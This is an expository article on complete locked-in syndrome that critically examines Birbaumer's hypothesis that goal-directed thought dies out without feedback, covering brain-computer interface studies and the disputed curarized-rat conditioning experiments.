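# Complete locked-in syndrome and the claim that goal-directed thought dies out

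## What complete locked-in syndrome is and how it is studied

A person with locked-in syndrome is awake and aware but almost entirely paralysed. They cannot speak, swallow or move their arms or legs, and usually communicate by moving their eyes or blinking in code. In complete locked-in syndrome, the person also loses control of their eyes and cannot communicate at all. According to *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, an article on reading mental states from brain signals, this happens mainly in the late stages of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles.

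The psychologist Niels Birbaumer has proposed that people with complete locked-in syndrome gradually stop thinking in a goal-directed way because their thoughts no longer make anything happen. The proposal matters for these patients' care and for the question of whether a mind can keep predicting the world without acting on it. It is very hard to test because the patients cannot answer questions.

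### The forms of the syndrome

Neurologists distinguish three forms of locked-in syndrome by how much movement remains. In the classic form, the person can still blink and move the eyes up and down. In the incomplete form, the person can also make some other movements, usually with the fingers or toes. In the total form, the person cannot move at all. Kübler, Kotchoubey and colleagues (2001), in *Brain-Computer Communication*, trace the contrast between "classic" and "total" to a 1979 paper by Bauer, Gerstenbrand and Rumpl. Later writers also call the total form "complete". ALS researchers mostly speak of the locked-in state (LIS), where some voluntary movement still allows communication, and the completely locked-in state (CLIS), where none does.

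*Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* lists the usual diagnostic criteria, which come from the American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine: sustained eye opening, preserved basic cognitive abilities, a very weak or absent voice, paralysis or severe weakness of all four limbs, and communication mainly through eye movements or blinking. Patients in CLIS by definition cannot communicate this way, so an examiner can no longer check their cognitive abilities at the bedside by asking questions. The phrase "completely locked-in" still implies an intact mind, as in the milder forms, even though the examination that supported that assumption is no longer possible. According to the Swedish study, doctors need electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to establish that a person with the total form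 is conscious at all.

All forms of locked-in syndrome (LIS) are rare. Norwegian hospitals must refer all their locked-in patients to one national unit. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports from the unit's registry that 51 people in a population of 5.5 million had complete or incomplete LIS lasting more than six weeks in 2021. Studies of complete locked-in syndrome (CLIS) therefore tend to describe one patient or a handful.

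### How people become locked in

The most common cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the front of the pons, part of the brainstem. Nerve fibres from the motor cortex pass through it on their way to the spinal cord and the nerves of the face and throat. *Locked-in syndrome responding to endovascular treatment* explains that a clot in the basilar artery, which supplies the area, damages these fibres but spares the brainstem system that keeps a person awake. The cerebrum, above the damage, is mostly unharmed. Schiff (2026), in *Locked-In Syndrome*, a reference entry for clinicians, adds that the lesion damages the centres for horizontal gaze, so patients can look up and down but not sideways. Doctors may think these patients are unconscious because they do not pull away from pain or respond in any of the usual ways, so Schiff advises asking every patient who cannot move to blink or look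 up.

Guillain-Barré syndrome can cause similar paralysis in a different way. The immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, and the muscles weaken because the brain's signals do not reach them. The most severe cases paralyze the face, eyes and breathing muscles, and *A Case of Acute Motor Axonal Neuropathy Mimicking Brain Death* warns that doctors can mistake such patients for brain-dead. Patients can recover, though Schiff says that recovery takes months and is seldom complete. In *Pan-neurofascin autoimmune nodoparanodopathy*, Krim, Masri and colleagues (2025) argue that even a completely locked-in state may be curable when nerve inflammation causes it. Patients who recover from total paralysis can describe what it was like, which almost no one with ALS can do.

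ALS is slower and does not reverse. It kills motor neurons in the cortex and spinal cord. Paralysis most often starts in the legs, moves to the hands and arms, and finally reaches breathing, swallowing and the face. Without a ventilator, most patients die when their breathing fails. A ventilator connected through an opening in the windpipe can add years, but it does not stop the degeneration, as Bublitz, Becker and colleagues (2026) stress in *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS*. People with ALS reach CLIS because life support has kept them alive past the stage at which the disease would otherwise have killed them.

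### The slide from LIS to CLIS

Hayashi, Mochizuki and colleagues (2016), in *Clinicopathological characteristics of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, divide the decline of communication in ventilated patients into five stages. At Stage I the patient communicates in sentences, at Stage II in single words, and at Stage III only by yes or no. At Stage IV the yes or no is sometimes too uncertain to read. At Stage V, which is CLIS, the patient cannot communicate at all. Most patients die before reaching Stage V. Of 320 people with ALS in the group's autopsy records from two Japanese centres, 11 had reached it. These 11 needed a ventilator an average of 17 months after their first symptoms and lost all communication at about 70 months. One of them lived another 16 years after that.

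All 11 relied on their eyes alone just before communication ended. Their eye movement failed in a regular order, first vertical and then horizontal, and what remained became slow and stopped. After a stroke of the pons, by contrast, vertical movement survives. Ramos Murguialday, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked-in state*, followed one patient for nine months across the transition, with 112 electrodes inside the skull and further sensors on the muscles. They found that the patient kept control of the eye muscles longer than the anal sphincter, which doctors had long assumed was the last muscle under voluntary control in ALS.

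The boundary between LIS and CLIS is less clear than the stages suggest. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, state that no universally accepted clinical definition separates the two, and that in practice clinicians draw the line where communication stops. Their patient's history shows how much that line depends on the method of communication. He was born in 1985, received his diagnosis in August 2015, and was on a ventilator by July 2016. He used a commercial eye-tracker for a year, until he could no longer hold his gaze still. His family then devised a paper-based spelling system in which any visible eye movement meant yes and the lack of one meant no. When they could no longer see the movements reliably, he spelled using electrodes beside his eyes that picked up the voltage an eye produces as it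 turns. He used this method until February 2019, when the signal fell below 20 millionths of a volt.

Chaudhary and colleagues classed him as completely locked-in from about then. Yet when they went back over the recordings, they still found a statistically significant difference between his eye signals for "yes" and "no". The difference showed only across tens of trials, and not in every session, so it was useless for conversation. They concede that more sensitive measurements might have revealed some voluntary control, which would mean he was not in CLIS. This matters for any claim about what happens to thought after all movement is lost, because that description usually means that nobody could find a usable movement.

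Bublitz and colleagues use the term "communicative ambiguity" for the border zone in which a patient still produces signals but nobody can tell whether he or she intends them. One of their patients, a 64-year-old woman, had written that her ventilator should be turned off once she could no longer communicate with her eyes. When only flickers and inconsistent eyelid movements remained, nurses interpreted them as a will to live, her family could not agree on whether to prolong her life, and she could not make her wishes clear.

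### Absent thought or an absent channel

If a researcher asks a person in CLIS a question and records no answer, the researcher cannot tell why from the missing answer alone. The person may have stopped forming intentions, as Birbaumer proposes, or may be asleep or have dementia. The person may also be thinking normally and trying to reply, but with equipment that cannot detect the attempt.

Dementia is a serious candidate explanation, because the loss of drive it can cause could look from outside exactly like an extinction of goals. Bublitz and colleagues estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of ALS patients develop mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and that 15 per cent eventually meet the criteria for frontotemporal dementia, which damages judgement and motivation. At autopsy, four of the 11 Stage V patients studied by Hayashi and colleagues had severe atrophy of the cerebrum, with brains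 weighing under a kilogram. The other seven did not, and Hayashi and colleagues conclude that a person can reach CLIS without damage to the cerebral cortex beyond its motor areas. Nagao, in *Clinical feature of ALS with communication disturbance*, describes a similar spread in the brain scans of six living patients, from nearly normal to extreme shrinkage. None of Hayashi's 11 patients had shown signs of cognitive impairment while they could still communicate, but this comes from medical records, some of them decades old, and mild impairment is easy to miss in someone who answers with eye movements. Nobody could test the patients once they reached Stage V.

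People locked in by a stroke have normal patterns of sleep and waking on the EEG. Those with ALS in CLIS often do not, and Chaudhary and colleagues list irregular sleep-wake cycles among the reasons why brain-computer communication may fail. All 11 patients in the autopsies had moderate or severe degeneration of the brainstem reticular formation, which contains much of the arousal system and which a typical locked-in stroke spares. Hayashi and colleagues discuss this damage mainly in connection with movement, so its effect on wakefulness is a guess. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from alert stroke patients to people with ALS who can no longer move their eyes. Doctors ordinarily judge arousal from motor responses, and *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* calls the diagnosis of consciousness in CLIS clinically impossible or very delayed.

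Impaired senses can also prevent communication. In the patient whom Ramos Murguialday and colleagues recorded, sounds and passive limb movements still evoked a brain response in CLIS, but vibration on the skin did not. Chaudhary's patient had poor sight because his corneas had dried out. Patients who do not see the screen or feel the cue will not respond to it, whatever their state of mind.

A reliable answer shows that the person heard and understood the question, intended a reply and managed to give it, while a failure shows only that at least one of these steps failed. Some apparent successes are due to chance, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right on average. In a test of ten questions, guessing yields seven or more correct answers about 17 per cent of the time; in a test of a hundred, it yields 70 or more less than once in ten thousand. Researchers therefore need to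 ask many questions whose answers they already know before they can trust a reply to a question whose answer they don't know.

### The brain signals

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records a person's brain activity and turns it into a choice, a letter or a command, so the person doesn't need to use any muscles. Studies of locked-in patients use a few kinds of signal.

Slow cortical potentials are gradual shifts in the voltage of the EEG that last from half a second to ten seconds or more. With training, people can make them more positive or more negative and so choose between two options.

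The P300 is a positive peak in the EEG roughly 300 milliseconds after a stimulus that matters to the person. In a typical speller, the rows and columns of a grid of letters light up in turn, and the computer looks for the row and column that evoke the peak. A single P300 is smaller than the background activity, so the computer averages the responses to many flashes.

When someone looks at a light that flickers at a fixed rate, their visual cortex oscillates at the same rate, which is called a steady-state visual response. If each option on a screen flickers at a different rate, the EEG shows which one the person is attending to, provided they can still see it.

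Near-infrared light passes through the scalp and skull, and blood absorbs it differently depending on how much oxygen it carries. Sensors on the head can therefore track oxygenation in the brain's outer layer, though the changes take several seconds.

Implanted electrodes pick up the firing of individual nerve cells or small clusters. Implanting them is invasive, but the signal is much more local than any recorded from the scalp. Chaudhary and colleagues used two arrays of 64 electrodes, each electrode 1.5 millimetres long, and counted how often nearby cells fired.

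Kübler and colleagues sort interfaces by what the user has to do. Some, like the P300 speller, rely on a response that the brain already produces. Others require a new skill, which the user acquires through neurofeedback. A moving cursor or a changing tone displays some measure of brain activity from moment to moment, and the user learns to change it. Kübler and colleagues thought that the field had worked hard on signal processing but neglected the psychology of learning. Birbaumer, one of the co-authors, later drew on that psychology to explain why patients in CLIS failed.

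### Conditioning and extinction

Operant conditioning is learning from consequences. A child who gets a biscuit after saying "please" says "please" more often. The child learns because the outcome depends on what they do, a relationship called contingency. If biscuits came at random, the child would have no reason to say "please". Neurofeedback works on the same principle, except that the person changes their brain activity instead of saying a word and gets a tone or a success signal instead of a biscuit.

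In classical conditioning, a learner comes to expect one stimulus after another, regardless of what the learner does. For example, someone who has had painful fillings tenses at the sound of a dentist's drill before anything hurts. Since this kind of learning requires no action, it could in principle continue in a person who cannot move.

Extinction is the decline of a learned response once the consequence that maintained it stops. If an office coffee machine breaks, people press the button a few more times over the first mornings and then walk past it. They still know how to press it, and once the machine is fixed the habit returns, usually much faster than it formed. Extinction is therefore different from losing an ability, and a person who has stopped trying may be able to start again. For someone in CLIS, every attempt to move or signal fails, and Birbaumer hypothesizes that the intentions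 behind the attempts eventually die out too.

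## Birbaumer's hypothesis that goal-directed thought dies out

Birbaumer's hypothesis combines the psychology of extinction with ideomotor theory, a much older account of intention. According to this theory, a person starts an action by thinking of its effect. Someone who reaches for a light switch thinks of the room getting brighter, and the thought sets off the arm movement because the two have occurred together hundreds of times. Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024), in *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, trace the theory to Aristotle and William James. They state a strong form of it, in which people first perceive their movements and only then form thoughts about them. Birbaumer's review *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* has an even stronger motto, from the psychologist Margaret Washburn: "Whatever interferes with tentative movements will inhibit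 all thinking".

If the idea of an effect merely starts an action, the idea could easily persist after the action becomes impossible. A paralysed man could keep thinking of the lit room. Birbaumer's hypothesis requires something closer to the strong form, in which ideas depend on movement and its effects to persist.

### The argument in steps

Silvoni and colleagues, including Birbaumer, describe the learning as a chain of stimulus, response and effect. For example, a nurse comes into the room (stimulus), a locked-in patient looks up (response), and the nurse fetches the letter board (effect). The patient expects the board before looking up. If the nurse doesn't fetch it, the patient notices the difference and looks up for longer next time. After enough repetitions, the patient has an idea of asking for the board and can call up that idea on purpose.

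The effect has to reach the patient through the senses because nerve cells have no receptors for their own electrical activity. People therefore learn to control that activity indirectly, *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* explains, by perceiving what it changes in the world. The physiologist Eberhard Fetz gave a monkey fruit juice or food for changing how fast cells in its cortex fired, and the monkey learned to do it. If the firing of a few cells can be a learned response, perhaps an intention can be one too, and then it could also go extinct. The argument runs as follows:

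1. People acquire ideas of action through chains of stimulus, response and effect.
2. Complete paralysis removes the effect. The person tries to look up or call out, and nothing happens.
3. A response that no longer produces its effect gradually goes extinct.
4. Intentions and other goal-directed ideas are responses of this kind, so they go extinct as well.

Step 3 is about as well established as anything in psychology, at least for lever pressing. Step 4 is much less certain, because people in LIS have lost the effects of nearly every movement they learned, yet many of them have plenty of goals. *Locked Out* (2017), an article on the ethics of brain-computer interfaces, mentions a locked-in man, Philippe Vigand, who plays bridge, dabbles in the stock market and has written a book. If ideas went extinct one by one as the movements linked to them failed, he should have lost most of his.

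Birbaumer can reply that one working channel is enough, because a person who can blink in code can ask for anything. This would explain why trouble should begin only at CLIS. But it changes step 3 from a claim about the extinction of a particular response, like looking up, to a claim about the extinction of something more general, like the expectation that trying is worthwhile. We can't learn much about the loss of such an expectation from evidence about lever presses.

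Silvoni and colleagues write that the extinction may be either the cause or the consequence of a decline in synaptic plasticity, the capacity of connections between nerve cells to change. Extinction is a form of learning, so a patient whose brain had already lost its plasticity would have trouble learning that their efforts fail. If the loss of plasticity comes first, the patient has a general learning deficit, and the missing rewards may have little to do with it.

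### From "may extinguish" to "extinguish" and back

Silvoni and colleagues trace the hypothesis to Birbaumer's 2006 article *Breaking the silence*. They admit that the first version of the hypothesis didn't specify how long a person must be completely paralysed before goal-directed thought dies out entirely.

Birbaumer and Cohen (2007), in *Brain–computer interfaces*, used the idea to explain why attempts to train patients already in CLIS had failed. They proposed that the cause was a lack of contingency between the patients' thoughts and what happened next. But a BCI supplies a contingency, because a tone or a cursor responds to the patient's brain activity. The explanation therefore also has to assume that the months without any contingency before training had already extinguished goal-directed thought.

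Birbaumer, Ramos Murguialday and Cohen (2008), in *Brain–computer interface in paralysis*, wrote that goal-directed and voluntary thought processes "may over time extinguish" without reinforcement, and called this a hypothesis worth testing. They offered it as one possible explanation for the failed training attempts and for failures to replicate learning in paralysed rats. In the same review they described cognitive functions in total locked-in syndrome as intact, so they can't have meant that thinking stops altogether.

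In the subtitle of *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, Kübler and Birbaumer (2008) ask whether goal-directed thinking becomes extinct in completely paralysed patients. In the abstract, they leave open whether patients can carry learned brain control over from LIS into CLIS, but conclude that voluntary brain regulation for communication is possible at every stage of paralysis except CLIS. They had data on seven patients in CLIS, none of whom had regained even yes-or-no communication. These cases are good reason to say that nobody in CLIS had regained communication by then, but they only weakly support the claim that it is impossible.

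Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues (2012) made the claim most firmly in *Ideomotor silence*. They first call the paper "some speculations", but in the next sentence they report evidence that learned responses and "intentional cognitive processes extinguish" after long complete paralysis in ALS, dropping the earlier "may" and question mark. Their evidence still came from paralysed rats and ALS patients, with some preliminary data added. From these data they suggested that classical conditioning was the only way left to communicate with such patients.

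Birbaumer and Hummel hedged the hypothesis again in *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)* (2014). They borrowed the notion of a "thought pump", a mechanism in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, that keeps thoughts moving, from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. They argue that this pump may go extinct in totally locked-in people, "at least partially". This claim is more tentative than the 2012 version and says that less is lost, though a failing thought pump sounds like a bigger loss than a failing response.

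By 2017 Birbaumer was describing the theory differently again, as a claim about communication rather than thought. Switzerland Global Enterprise's *paralyzed patients communicate first time* quotes him as saying that new results (from a study the journal later retracted) overturned his theory that people with complete locked-in syndrome "are not capable of communication". In his 2024 review he moves further from the idea that thought dies out, writing that thinking and feeling are "most likely normal", at least early in CLIS.

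Other writers have often given the hypothesis in its strongest form. *Locked Out* quotes a version that predicts a "cessation of voluntary cognitive activity, goal directed thinking and imagery", and attributes this to a loss of will, in which the ability to form intentions eventually vanishes because decisions never lead to anything. In *Optical brain imaging and its application to neurofeedback*, a review of methods that measure brain activity with light, the hypothesis predicts that these activities would stop once a patient has entered CLIS. This version leaves out "over time", which makes the hypothesis much easier to refute, since one patient who communicated in the first week of CLIS would be enough. Both publications also mention fragmented sleep as a problem, because a patient in CLIS can fall into deep sleep in the middle of a daytime session, sometimes for only tens of seconds.

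### Three things a patient might lose

These versions run together at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest version of the hypothesis is that patients in CLIS can no longer change their brain activity to produce a tone or move a cursor, and can't learn to do so. BCI training tests this directly, provided that the patient is awake and can hear or feel the feedback. The most informative result would come from a patient who fails at operant training but whose brain still learns by classical conditioning. That patient's brain could still process sound and learn, so the deficit would be specific to learning from consequences.

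It would be more serious if the patient lost intentions and no longer wanted to ask for a drink, answer a question or get a nurse's attention. Failed training is poor evidence of this, because a patient may want to control a brain signal and still be unable to. In his 2024 review, Birbaumer recalls that people with severe epilepsy, who could all move and talk, needed more than 50 hours of neurofeedback to learn to control their slow cortical potentials. A lack of control after the first 20 hours would not have shown that they had no intentions.

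Covert command-following is a better test. If researchers ask a patient to imagine moving a hand, and the matching brain activity appears each time they ask, the patient is forming an intention on request. An unprompted message would be even better evidence, because nobody else would have supplied the goal.

The most extreme claim is that thinking in general dies out, including understanding, remembering and daydreaming. A test of this doesn't require the patient to want anything. Healthy listeners show a distinct EEG response to a word that makes no sense in its sentence, and the same response in a patient with CLIS would be evidence that they still process meaning. People who recover from total paralysis can also say whether they kept thinking, although few were paralysed for as long as people with ALS are.

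Birbaumer's own proposals count against this last reading. The conditioning that *Ideomotor silence* recommends is "semantic", which means the brain's response attaches to the meaning of what the patient hears. The experimenter might pair true statements with one stimulus and false statements with another, until the brain responds differently to each. This can only work in someone who understands the statements and knows which are true, so a patient without any thoughts would be as hard to condition this way as to train.

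*Ideomotor silence* mentions learned responses and intentional processes together, so the first two readings are probably closest to what Birbaumer meant. The failed trainings support the first reading. They support the second only if we assume that a patient with intentions would have succeeded.

### How quickly should an intention die out?

A simple error-correction rule makes it easier to see what step 3 implies. Let V be the strength of a response, for example how ready a patient is to try to signal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let r be the outcome of an attempt, 1 if somebody answers and 0 if nothing happens. After each attempt V moves part of the way towards r:

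V becomes V + a(r − V)

The learning rate a sets how much of the error, r − V, is used to update the expectation, V. This is a simplified version of the comparison in ideomotor theory between the effect a person anticipates and the effect that follows.

If a = 0.1 and a patient starts at V = 1 and never gets an answer (r = 0), each attempt lowers V by 10%. V falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, and after n attempts it is 0.9 to the power n. After 22 attempts it is about 0.1.

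Nobody has measured a for the intentions of a paralysed person, and the predicted length of the decline depends heavily on it. The same decline takes about 230 attempts with a = 0.01 and about 2,300 with a = 0.001. For someone who tries ten times a day, that is about three weeks or seven and a half months, compared with two days for a = 0.1. All of these fit the phrase "over time". When a patient succeeds after some months in CLIS, a defender of the hypothesis can always say that the rate was slow and the patient hadn't been paralysed for long enough.

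People who are becoming discouraged also try less often. Suppose the number of attempts per day starts at ten and falls in proportion to V. With a = 0.1, V now takes eight or nine days to reach 0.1 instead of two, and about three months to reach 0.01 instead of four or five days. The decline slows because a patient who tries less often has fewer failures to learn from. So even if we accept the extinction step, it leads more naturally to a patient who seldom tries than to one who has no goals at all.

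### Problems with the extinction step

The rule is clearly wrong about relearning. An extinguished response usually returns much faster than it formed, as the coffee-machine habit does, but the rule predicts almost no difference. Under the rule, if V has dropped to 0.1 and every attempt then succeeds, V takes 21 attempts to climb back to 0.9, compared with 22 when learning from scratch.

Other findings support the same conclusion. An extinguished response often comes back by itself after a rest, and it can also come back when the animal is in a different place. If a rat learns to press a lever in one box, then stops pressing in a second box where the lever does nothing, it will often start again when it is back in the first. The rat seems to have learned that pressing didn't work in the second box at that time, without forgetting what it already knew.

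If intentions behave like lever presses, Birbaumer's hypothesis has trouble explaining the failed trainings. A BCI session brings new sounds, instructions and people, and an effect that at last depends on the patient, all of which help an extinguished response return. A patient whose intentions had been extinguished should therefore recover them fairly soon once the equipment responded. A patient who kept failing for dozens of sessions would more likely have some other problem, such as dementia, broken sleep or a signal that the equipment can't read.

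A defender could answer that no animal experiment resembles CLIS. Researchers extinguish one response over days or weeks, whereas every attempt to act fails for years in CLIS. A rat can also leave the experimental box, but the patient's paralysed body is part of every situation, so perhaps no session ever feels like a new place. But if this is right, the animal evidence for extinction that made step 3 look secure doesn't extend to CLIS.

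Many thoughts also have consequences that need no muscles. A woman lying in bed may try to recall a school friend's name and succeed, go through a song to calm herself, or work out why she and her sister quarrelled. In each case she gets what she aimed for. Under the error-correction rule, V settles at the average value of r, so if half of these efforts succeed, V settles at 0.5. Extinction would then mainly affect thoughts whose only reward was external, such as thoughts of calling, asking or reaching. That would be a terrible loss, but a narrower one than the loss of all goal-directed thought.

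The strong form of ideomotor theory avoids this problem because it makes remembering and imagining depend on movement too. The evidence for this is thin. Silvoni and colleagues cite findings that the motor cortex is active when people merely imagine an action, but concede this doesn't show that the motor system alone produces the imagining. They also report that people who learned to control their slow cortical potentials used sensations, feelings and emotions as well as ideas of action. They now suggest calling the theory "ideosensorimotor", to give hearing and touch a part in forming ideas. The change makes the theory more believable but weakens the argument from paralysis, since Birbaumer holds that hearing and touch stay normal in CLIS.

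Caregivers respond to the body of a person in CLIS all day long. In his 2024 review, Birbaumer describes a woman in Hamburg whose husband took her out in her wheelchair every day and sat up at night to watch her breathing when no nurse was there. Most of this care isn't a contingency in the sense that operant conditioning requires. A nurse who clears mucus from the windpipe is responding to the mucus, and would do the same whatever the patient wanted.

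But some care may come close. Fear can raise a patient's pulse, and a nurse who sees this on the monitor may come over and speak to her. Wishes can also come true by coincidence. If a patient wishes to be turned and someone turns her ten minutes later because it is on the schedule, her wish has come true as far as she can tell. If that happens with one wish in five, V settles at around 0.2 rather than zero. Silvoni and colleagues, however, think that the emotional exchange with carers can't begin in complete paralysis until the patient has learned a basic link between a brain response and its feedback. That is surely true of a conversation, but less obviously true of a raised pulse or a wish that happens to come true. Nobody knows whether either is enough to sustain an intention.

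### What would refute the hypothesis

Silvoni and colleagues say that one patient would be enough to disprove the hypothesis, if that person first learned to communicate with a BCI after entering CLIS and had never controlled the same system before. The BCI must also rely on operant learning, so success through classical conditioning wouldn't count.

These conditions exclude several impressive cases. Silvoni and colleagues set aside a recent speech implant that decodes words very accurately, because its user could still move his eyes and neck. Okahara, Takano and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*, describe a patient who kept control of a BCI after entering CLIS, but this case doesn't qualify either because the patient had learned to use the BCI earlier.

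A single success refutes all three readings for that patient at that time, but even a long series of failures would be only weak evidence that intentions had died out.

A single patient can refute the claim that nobody in CLIS can learn this way, but not the weaker claim that goal-directed thought "may" die out "at least partially" after an unspecified time. Silvoni and colleagues believe that the implanted patient of Chaudhary and colleagues did learn a new skill in CLIS, but they keep the hypothesis and ask for it to be reformulated. One possible reason they give for his success is that he had been completely paralysed for only about four months, though the condition they state at the start of their paper sets no minimum period.

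Earlier learning raises a similar problem. According to Silvoni and colleagues, learning BCI control "or any other" link between response and effect before complete paralysis should prevent the extinction. Taken literally, this means that extinction should not happen to anyone, because everyone who enters CLIS has spent a lifetime learning such links, and many used an eye-tracker until shortly before. The claim is also hard to reconcile with step 3, in which extinction is supposed to wear down earlier learning.

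A more sensible version is that a BCI learned in LIS protects the patient for as long as it stays in use, because the patient's thoughts keep having effects after the muscles have stopped working. Birbaumer and colleagues predicted in 2008 that training success should transfer from LIS to CLIS if the hypothesis is true, and Okahara's patient fits that prediction. But the patient fits equally well with the view that goal-directed thought doesn't die out in CLIS at all. To tell the two apart, researchers would need someone who learned a BCI in LIS, went without it for a long stretch of complete paralysis, and then tried it again. If goal-directed thought fades without effects, this person should have great difficulty, at least at first, so being able to use the BCI straight away would count against the hypothesis.

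## The paralysed rats offered as an animal model

Birbaumer supports his hypothesis with experiments on rats paralysed with curare, a plant poison. In the late 1960s the psychologists Neal Miller and Leo DiCara reported that such rats could learn to change their heart rate for a reward. Later attempts to repeat the result, including Miller's own, failed. Birbaumer takes this failure as a sign that an animal that can't move at all can no longer learn from consequences.

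### Why the rats had to be paralysed

Psychologists used to think that operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from rewards, worked only on the skeletal muscles, as when an animal learns to press a lever. They thought that responses of the heart, gut and glands could be changed only by classical conditioning, as when a dog learns to salivate at a signal for food. Miller wanted to know whether rewards could also change these visceral responses.

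An experiment on an ordinary rat can't show whether reward can change heart rate directly. If the rat gets a reward each time its heart speeds up, it may learn to tense its legs or breathe faster, and its heart will follow. The experimenter would then have trained a movement, which everyone already knew was possible. Curare blocks the signal from nerve to muscle, so the rat can't move and needs a ventilator to breathe, but it stays awake and its heart keeps beating.

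A rat paralysed with curare might still raise its heart rate indirectly. Its brain can send the command to struggle, and that command might speed up the heart even though no muscle contracts. This possibility was a nuisance for Miller, but it would be an interesting result for Birbaumer's hypothesis, because the rat would be using an attempted movement to get something it wanted.

A paralysed rat can't eat, so experimenters had to use other rewards. Some sent brief pulses of current into a part of the brain that rats will work to have stimulated. Others let the rat avoid an electric shock by changing its heart rate in time.

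### What Miller and DiCara reported

Jay Trowill, working with Miller, got the first positive result, but heart rates changed by only about 5 per cent. Miller and DiCara then used shaping, which means rewarding a small change at first and requiring larger ones as the animal improves. In 1967 they reported changes of about 20 per cent, with some rats speeding up their hearts and others slowing them down.

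Paralysis, artificial breathing and brain stimulation can all change a rat's heart rate without any learning, but they should shift it in the same direction whether the rat is rewarded for speeding it up or slowing it down. If the two groups' heart rates diverge, the difference should come from which change the experimenter rewarded. Miller and DiCara also trained rats to respond mainly during a signal that a reward was available. In another experiment, they reported that rats had learned to control the blood vessels of one ear differently from those of the other, which general excitement does not easily explain.

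The results helped launch biofeedback, which applies the method of neurofeedback to the rest of the body. If a rat could learn to lower its heart rate, perhaps a patient could learn to lower their blood pressure. Miller's reputation also made the reports more credible. In *Neal E. Miller*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Coons (2014) calls him "above all, consummate experimentalist" and notes that a professional newsletter ranked him among the ten most eminent psychologists of the twentieth century.

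Birbaumer was among those excited by the work. Around 1972 or 1973, as a young behaviour therapist from Vienna, he visited Miller's laboratory at Rockefeller University in New York. He has recalled that Miller showed him other experiments but couldn't show him the curare work because the graduate student responsible was away. The same day, another graduate student, Barry Dworkin, told him that the laboratory was having trouble replicating that work. Dworkin and Birbaumer became friends and worked together for decades.

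### The failures to replicate

Miller himself made the problems with curarized rats public. *Visceral Learning* (Dworkin and Miller, 2017), a chapter first published in 1974, discussed these recent difficulties and what they meant for research on people. Artificial breathing raised the rats' heart rate, and curare raised it further, so the animals were already far from normal when training began. Dworkin and Miller were still hopeful about visceral learning in humans, for which the evidence seemed to be getting stronger.

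Researchers at a conference in the same period debated whether the paralysed rat was a suitable animal for studying the question. How an experimenter gave the curare, and even how the rat had been handled beforehand, could greatly change how its heart behaved. Some argued that curare also blocked much of the signal in the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. If so, a rat might be unable to slow its heart however well it had learned that doing so brought a reward.

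Some later experiments succeeded. In 1974 another group punished paralysed rats for changes in heart rate and found reliable differences in both directions in two of three experiments. One of the two used a form of curare, and the other used succinylcholine, a different paralysing drug. The third experiment also used succinylcholine, but its rats showed no such difference by the end of training. The choice of drug therefore can't fully explain why some experiments succeeded and others failed.

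*Operant conditioning of heart rate in curarized rats* (1975) shows how hard it was to interpret even a success, because the rats' circulation was changing during the session whether or not they were learning anything. Rats that could avoid shocks by raising their heart rate showed a small but statistically significant rise, and rats that could avoid them by lowering it showed a large fall. The control rats' heart rate didn't drift over the 90 minutes, which makes these differences look like learning. But the amount of blood the control rats' hearts pumped fell significantly, so each beat must have been moving less blood. In the rats trained to slow their hearts, output dropped even more than heart rate did.

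In another set of experiments, increases in heart rate were easier to train than decreases. The experimenter attributed this partly to the reward, which affected heart rate by itself. So the direction that rats "learn" best seems to depend on the set-up, as we would expect if the drug, the ventilator and the reward all act on the heart.

Dworkin tried for years to reproduce the original effect. In 1986 he and Miller reported that they had failed to replicate visceral learning in curarized rats. They concluded that its existence remained unproven, but that neither the original experiments nor the replications had the controls needed to rule it out. Birbaumer recalls that Dworkin suspected "experimenter effects" behind the early successes, meaning that people who knew which result they wanted had unintentionally influenced it. Experimenters have many chances to do this with a ventilated rat,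 because they have to adjust the air supply, decide when the heart rate is steady enough to begin, and judge which animals are too ill to count.

During the years of work, Dworkin did find another kind of learning in paralysed animals. Classical conditioning could change the firing of their nerves.

### From the rats to the patients

In 2007 Birbaumer cited "chronically curarized rats" in support of his explanation for the failed BCI trainings. *Ideomotor silence* likewise treats the loss of operant learning in paralysed patients and curarized rats as one phenomenon. Both the rat and the patient are awake and ventilated, and neither learns to produce an effect that the experimenter has made dependent on a response inside the body. Since classical conditioning still works in the rat, it may work in the patient too.

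The word "chronically" does not fit the failure that Dworkin and Miller published in 1986. That result came from the "acute" preparation, in which the experimenter paralyses the rat for the experiment and trains it soon afterwards. Birbaumer now thinks that a person who cannot communicate may, over several years, partly lose the ability to think. A rat paralysed shortly before training has had no comparable period in which to lose that ability.

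Perhaps a rat gives up faster than a person. Suppose that 100 failed attempts to move are enough to extinguish the expectation that trying is worthwhile. A struggling rat could make that many in ten minutes, and a patient who tries to signal ten times a day would reach that number in ten days. The patient should then be as hard to train as the rat. But Silvoni and colleagues count the implanted patient's four months of complete paralysis as a short time. If extinction takes longer than four months in people, then extinction within ten minutes in a rat needs a separate explanation. Rats and people may differ, but then we can learn little from the rats about how long extinction takes in a patient.

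The rats were rewarded whenever their heart rate changed enough in the right direction, so in the error-correction rule r was 1 and V should have risen. They failed to acquire a new response while rewards were available, whereas Birbaumer's hypothesis is that people lose old responses because rewards have stopped. If paralysis prevents operant learning even when rewards are available, a patient could fail at BCI training on the first day of CLIS without having lost any intentions.

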